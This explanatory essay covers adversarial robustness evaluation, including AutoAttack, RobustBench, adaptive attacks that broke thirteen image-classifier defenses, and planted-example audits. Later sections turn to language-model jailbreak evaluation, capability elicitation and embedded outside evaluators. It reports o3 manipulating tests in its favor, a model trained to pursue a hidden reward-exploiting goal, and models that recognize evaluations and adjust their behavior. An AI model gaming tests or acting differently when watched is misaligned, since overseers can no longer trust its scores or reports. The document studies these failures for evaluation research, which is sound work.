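On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same accuracy. On each of the others, at least one attack fails badly while another works, which is a practical reason to use different kinds of attack. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, leaving its accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on unaltered images. The DLR version of APGD was the most dependable. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any of the 49 models, while each of the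 other three fell at least 59 points behind on some model. On MNIST, though, Square Attack gave the lowest or joint lowest accuracy for all nine networks. That fits the earlier evidence that gradients are a poor guide on those nearly black-and-white pictures.

### A public ranking

Croce and Hein's retests covered defenses at one point in time. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a public leaderboard. It uses three sets of pictures, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The limits are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 on the two CIFAR sets, and 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet. Separate rankings cover ordinary damage to pictures, with no attacker involved.

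To enter a model, researchers must have a public paper and share the trained network with the organizers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organizers can temporarily list an entry without the network, but they mark it as unverified. They also put many of the networks, with the owners' permission, in a collection called the Model Zoo, which held more than 80 by 2021. A user can load any of them with two lines of code. Foolbox and similar libraries had supplied attacks but not a current collection of defended models. Researchers had mostly tested their new attacks on the same two well-known defenses, so an attack could end up tuned to those two.

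The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model, so an attack designed for one defense can correct AutoAttack's figure. In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 model scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% once its makers' own, slightly stronger test was included. A much larger correction came from a rule that Croce and colleagues credit to the 2019 guidelines, which Rauber helped write. This rule is the clearest documented link between the guidelines and the benchmark. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack lowered the k-winners-take-all network's score by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. When they gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points.

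Researchers still read the results this way. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a paper about faster adversarial training, reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing that APGD had missed, and treats this as consistent with no gradient masking.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of model: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that give random answers, and those that run an optimization for every input. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test measures them reliably. The third rule would exclude ABS, which searches for the best reconstruction of each picture before it answers. RobustBench also has no ranking for MNIST, the dataset ABS was built for. The organizers admit that the rules may bias the ranking and say they will relax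 them if reliable tests appear.

The ranking shows steady progress among the models it accepts. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analyzed the 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 L-infinity ranking, the newest of which were from 2024. A version of MeanSparse built on a very large network ranked first.

| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance 8/255 | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
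| Mądry and colleagues' network | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| Leader in 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| MeanSparse, leader in Bunzel's 2026 analysis | 75.3% | 93.6% |

Even the leader fails on about a quarter of the pictures when an attacker can shift each pixel by eight brightness levels. It also makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% of them right. Bunzel complains that papers on robust models rarely report this loss of accuracy.

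### Does the benchmark test the right thing?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack's perturbations are unrealistically strong. They attacked undefended networks with AutoAttack and five attacks from Foolbox, then tested whether a simple detector could identify the altered images from their spatial frequencies. On CIFAR-10, every AutoAttack image fooled the network, but one version of the detector caught them all. That version missed 53% of DeepFool's images, about as many as guessing would, and 43% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

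They also doubt that results on small pictures carry over to larger ones. The detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels across, but only 4% at 64 pixels.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest change that works, which is tiny on an undefended network. Most of AutoAttack's members may use the whole permitted range, since the benchmark measures only whether a mistake exists within it. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller limits and still found AutoAttack easy to detect. But they did not try it on the robust networks that RobustBench ranks, where small changes fail more often and every attack would have to make larger ones. They also did not design an attack to evade the detector. Their results show that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect when no one has tried to disguise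 them. This matters to anyone planning to deploy a detector, but it doesn't make the leaderboard's robust accuracies wrong.

A broader objection to all norm-bounded tests is that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. They can rotate a picture or put a sticker on an object, and someone disguising malware can rewrite the program freely as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues grant that robustness to small perturbations does not imply robustness to such attacks, but they argue that a model that can't withstand small norm-bounded changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic conditions too. Croce and colleagues agree and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

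On this view, a low score should count against a model more than a high score counts in its favor. Carlini and colleagues offer no measurements to support their reply, which is most convincing when the real attacker can do everything the simulated one can. RobustBench gives its simulated attacker full access to the network. A real attacker who can only send images to an online service, or who must also get past a detector, may fail against a model that scores badly on the leaderboard.

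## Why must a test adapt to the defense, and what follows for AI safety evaluation?

A model is robust if no attack within the threat model can fool it. One successful attack disproves robustness, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are, so Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". A failed attack counts as evidence only if it had a fair chance of succeeding. Off-the-shelf attacks often don't have that chance, because their inventors tuned them against the defenses of their time. Such an attack may fail on a new defense simply because something in the design interferes with it, as gradient masking does.

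Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers who have finished a defense to try to break it. The researchers should work out why existing attacks might fail, then build an adaptive attack, which is one designed with those reasons in mind. They should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, but only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the model.

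### Thirteen defenses tested again

Researchers took up this advice quickly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the defenses had also improved, they picked thirteen from three leading machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They reported on all thirteen. The sample was not random, so it can't give a failure rate for all defenses of the period.

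The adaptive attacks broke all thirteen defenses, cutting accuracy well below the published figures. Most of the defenses added no robustness. Twelve of the teams that built them agreed that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

Almost all of the papers proposing the defenses had used adaptive attacks, but often ones that other researchers had adapted to an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

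One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, which Croce and Hein also retested with AutoAttack. Its designers deliberately made the gradients useless. Each layer keeps only its strongest signals, so a tiny change to the picture can alter which signals get through and make the output jump. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, they claimed a robust accuracy of 50.0% for an adversarially trained network and 13.1% for an ordinary one. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They also tried transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, but no attack that works from the defended network's own scores or decisions.

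Tramèr and colleagues, who used Foolbox for all their experiments on this defense, found the weakness in stages:

1. They ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck.
2. They plotted the network's scores along a line leading away from a picture. The scores stayed nearly flat, jumped, and went flat again, all within a change of 0.1%. A gradient therefore described only the short flat stretch where they had computed it.
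3. They guessed that an average over a wider area would reveal the overall slope, and estimated it from 20,000 random perturbations of the picture.
4. They repeated this for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.16% on the adversarially trained network and to 0% on the ordinary one.

This attack needs about two million evaluations of the network per picture, far more than AutoAttack uses. That many are unnecessary for a network whose gradients already work, so the attack makes little sense as part of a standard test. The defense also made adversarial training work much worse.

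Another of the thirteen defenses adds random noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the class scores shift too much. It can detect the pictures that ordinary attacks produce, which are either so close to the boundary between classes that noise changes the answer or classified with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, even with noise added. The designers had reported that the defense caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, but it caught none of these.

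Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If so, every evaluation depends partly on the tester's skill and effort, which readers can't easily judge from a paper.

### Testing the test

The usual way to expose a weak evaluation was to break the defense oneself. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check. Roland Zimmermann had worked on the Foolbox rewrite with Rauber, who was not involved in this study or in that of Tramèr and colleagues. The idea is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds one:

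1. Take a test picture. Draw many random points well within the permitted distance from it, and at least one point exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer. Train the new layer to give one answer for the picture and the inner points, and another for the points at the limit.
3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. If it does, every point at the limit is an adversarial example. If it doesn't, skip the picture.
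4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

An attack fails the test if it succeeds on fewer than 95% of the pictures. The planted examples might be so easy to find that even a weak attack would score well, so Zimmermann and colleagues also compared the attack with random guessing, using about as many guesses as the attack made queries. A good attack should do much better.

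Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, several of which Tramèr and colleagues had broken. Stronger attacks had already defeated eleven of the thirteen, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two, so all the original evaluations had been too weak. The test would have caught eleven of those thirteen weak evaluations.

One of the newly broken defenses had a published robust accuracy of 60.15%. The original attack succeeded on only 4% of the modified networks, which led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in the evaluation code. The bug let some of the network's internal settings change while the attack was running. After they fixed it and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test with a perfect score, and the defense's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

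The test missed two weak evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had given it the network's predictions instead of the correct labels, so when the network had misclassified a picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't reveal this error because the modified networks classify every picture correctly before the attack. In the other, the test was too easy because random guesses succeeded more than 75% of the time.

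Because all thirteen evaluations were weak, the 85% doesn't measure how often the test would reject a sound one. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that such rejections can happen if the planted examples are harder to find than the defense's natural ones.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar exercise with human investigators and a language model. They trained the model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scores answers during training. Four teams who did not know the goal then looked for anything wrong with the model. Three teams discovered the goal, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's weights (its learned parameters) and training data. One model and four teams are too few to measure how much such access helps, but the result fits the idea that how well a test finds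 problems depends on what the tester can see.

### Safeguards on language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters, and attackers try to get around both. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite the 2019 guidelines and the study by Tramèr and colleagues when they complain that many evaluations still lack rigor. Carlini is a co-author of all three papers, and Tramèr of the two later ones. Most of the 2025 paper, however, is about how the problem differs for language models.

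Language model evaluations lack an agreed limit on how much an attacker may change the input. The right answer for an image classifier depends on the picture, so if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" becomes the right answer. Researchers keep changes below a small limit, called epsilon, so that the right answer stays the same. A language model should withhold dangerous instructions whatever the user types, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to and there is no natural choice of epsilon. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial.

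Success is also harder to define. Anyone with the correct label can tell whether a classifier got a picture wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often have another language model judge the answers. Some of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A safeguard that filters answers with a model much like the judge can also score almost perfectly, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the filter.

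Rando and colleagues add that automated searches work poorly on text and that human experts still found stronger attacks. An automated test on text is therefore a less dependable minimum check than AutoAttack is for image classifiers. Companies also update closed models without notice, so two teams may unknowingly test different systems.

The case for adaptive attacks has held up despite these differences. Nasr and colleagues re-examined published safeguards that had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks. In October 2025, they reported that most of them failed against adaptive attacks.

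Others reply that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. Their claim is hard to establish if, as they also argue, nobody can measure worst-case security reliably. Successful attacks prove that a safeguard is incomplete, but they don't show how much harder it has become to break. If researchers want to measure progress, Rando and colleagues recommend that they work on small, precisely defined problems, as the field did with norm limits on images.

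### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and outside evaluators also test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as carry out a cyberattack. Bringing out the ability by giving the model suitable instructions, tools and enough attempts is known as elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, just as a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, and both errors make the system look safer. The similarity doesn't mean that capability testers took their methods from the work on image classifiers.

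For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released in 2025. METR expected higher scores "with more elicitation effort", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The guidelines advise doubling the number of attack steps, and evaluators can similarly give a model more attempts or better tools. If the score rises, the first score was too low.

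A capability score can also be too high, because a model that cheats may pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. METR noted that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favor. A successful attack on an image classifier doesn't have this problem, because anyone can give the altered picture to the classifier and see the wrong answer.

Language models may also recognize a test from signs that the situation is artificial, whereas an image classifier processes a picture the same way whether it comes from a tester or a real attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

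A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% doesn't measure how often behavior changed. However, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, reports that the most advanced models are increasingly able to recognize tests and adjust their behavior. The experts disagreed about how much we can learn from staged scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave.

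A language model that behaves well only because it recognizes the test may be harder to evaluate than a classifier that masks its gradients. A better attack can still find the classifier's adversarial examples, but repeating the same test will not reveal how the language model behaves elsewhere. Planting a fault in a model would help measure this problem only if the model hid the fault as well as another model would hide a natural one.

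### Who can repeat the test?

Tramèr and colleagues could study the code of all thirteen defenses because the designers had published it or supplied it on request. Tramèr's team then released its own attack code so others could check the work. Companies keep many of the leading language models closed, partly because a released model can be misused, which was not a concern for makers of small image classifiers. Some companies instead let selected outsiders examine their models' internals.

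Anthropic took this route in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make all the evidence public because some of it might help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

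Such redactions can be extensive. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they can't check that evidence.

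OpenAI announced its own program the same month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

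Transluce's project is the closest in purpose to the planted-example test because it examines OpenAI's own tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

Critics say the companies keep too much control. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the program falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Companies can also refuse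 access altogether. In September, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its then-latest model to AISI, although AISI later tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release.

Evaluators inside a company can learn things they could not learn from a released model, such as how the company trains its models and uses them internally, but their results are harder for others to check. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. When Croce and Hein doubted a published robustness figure, they could usually obtain the network and retest it, but someone who doubts a redacted report has to rely on another evaluator the company agrees to let in.
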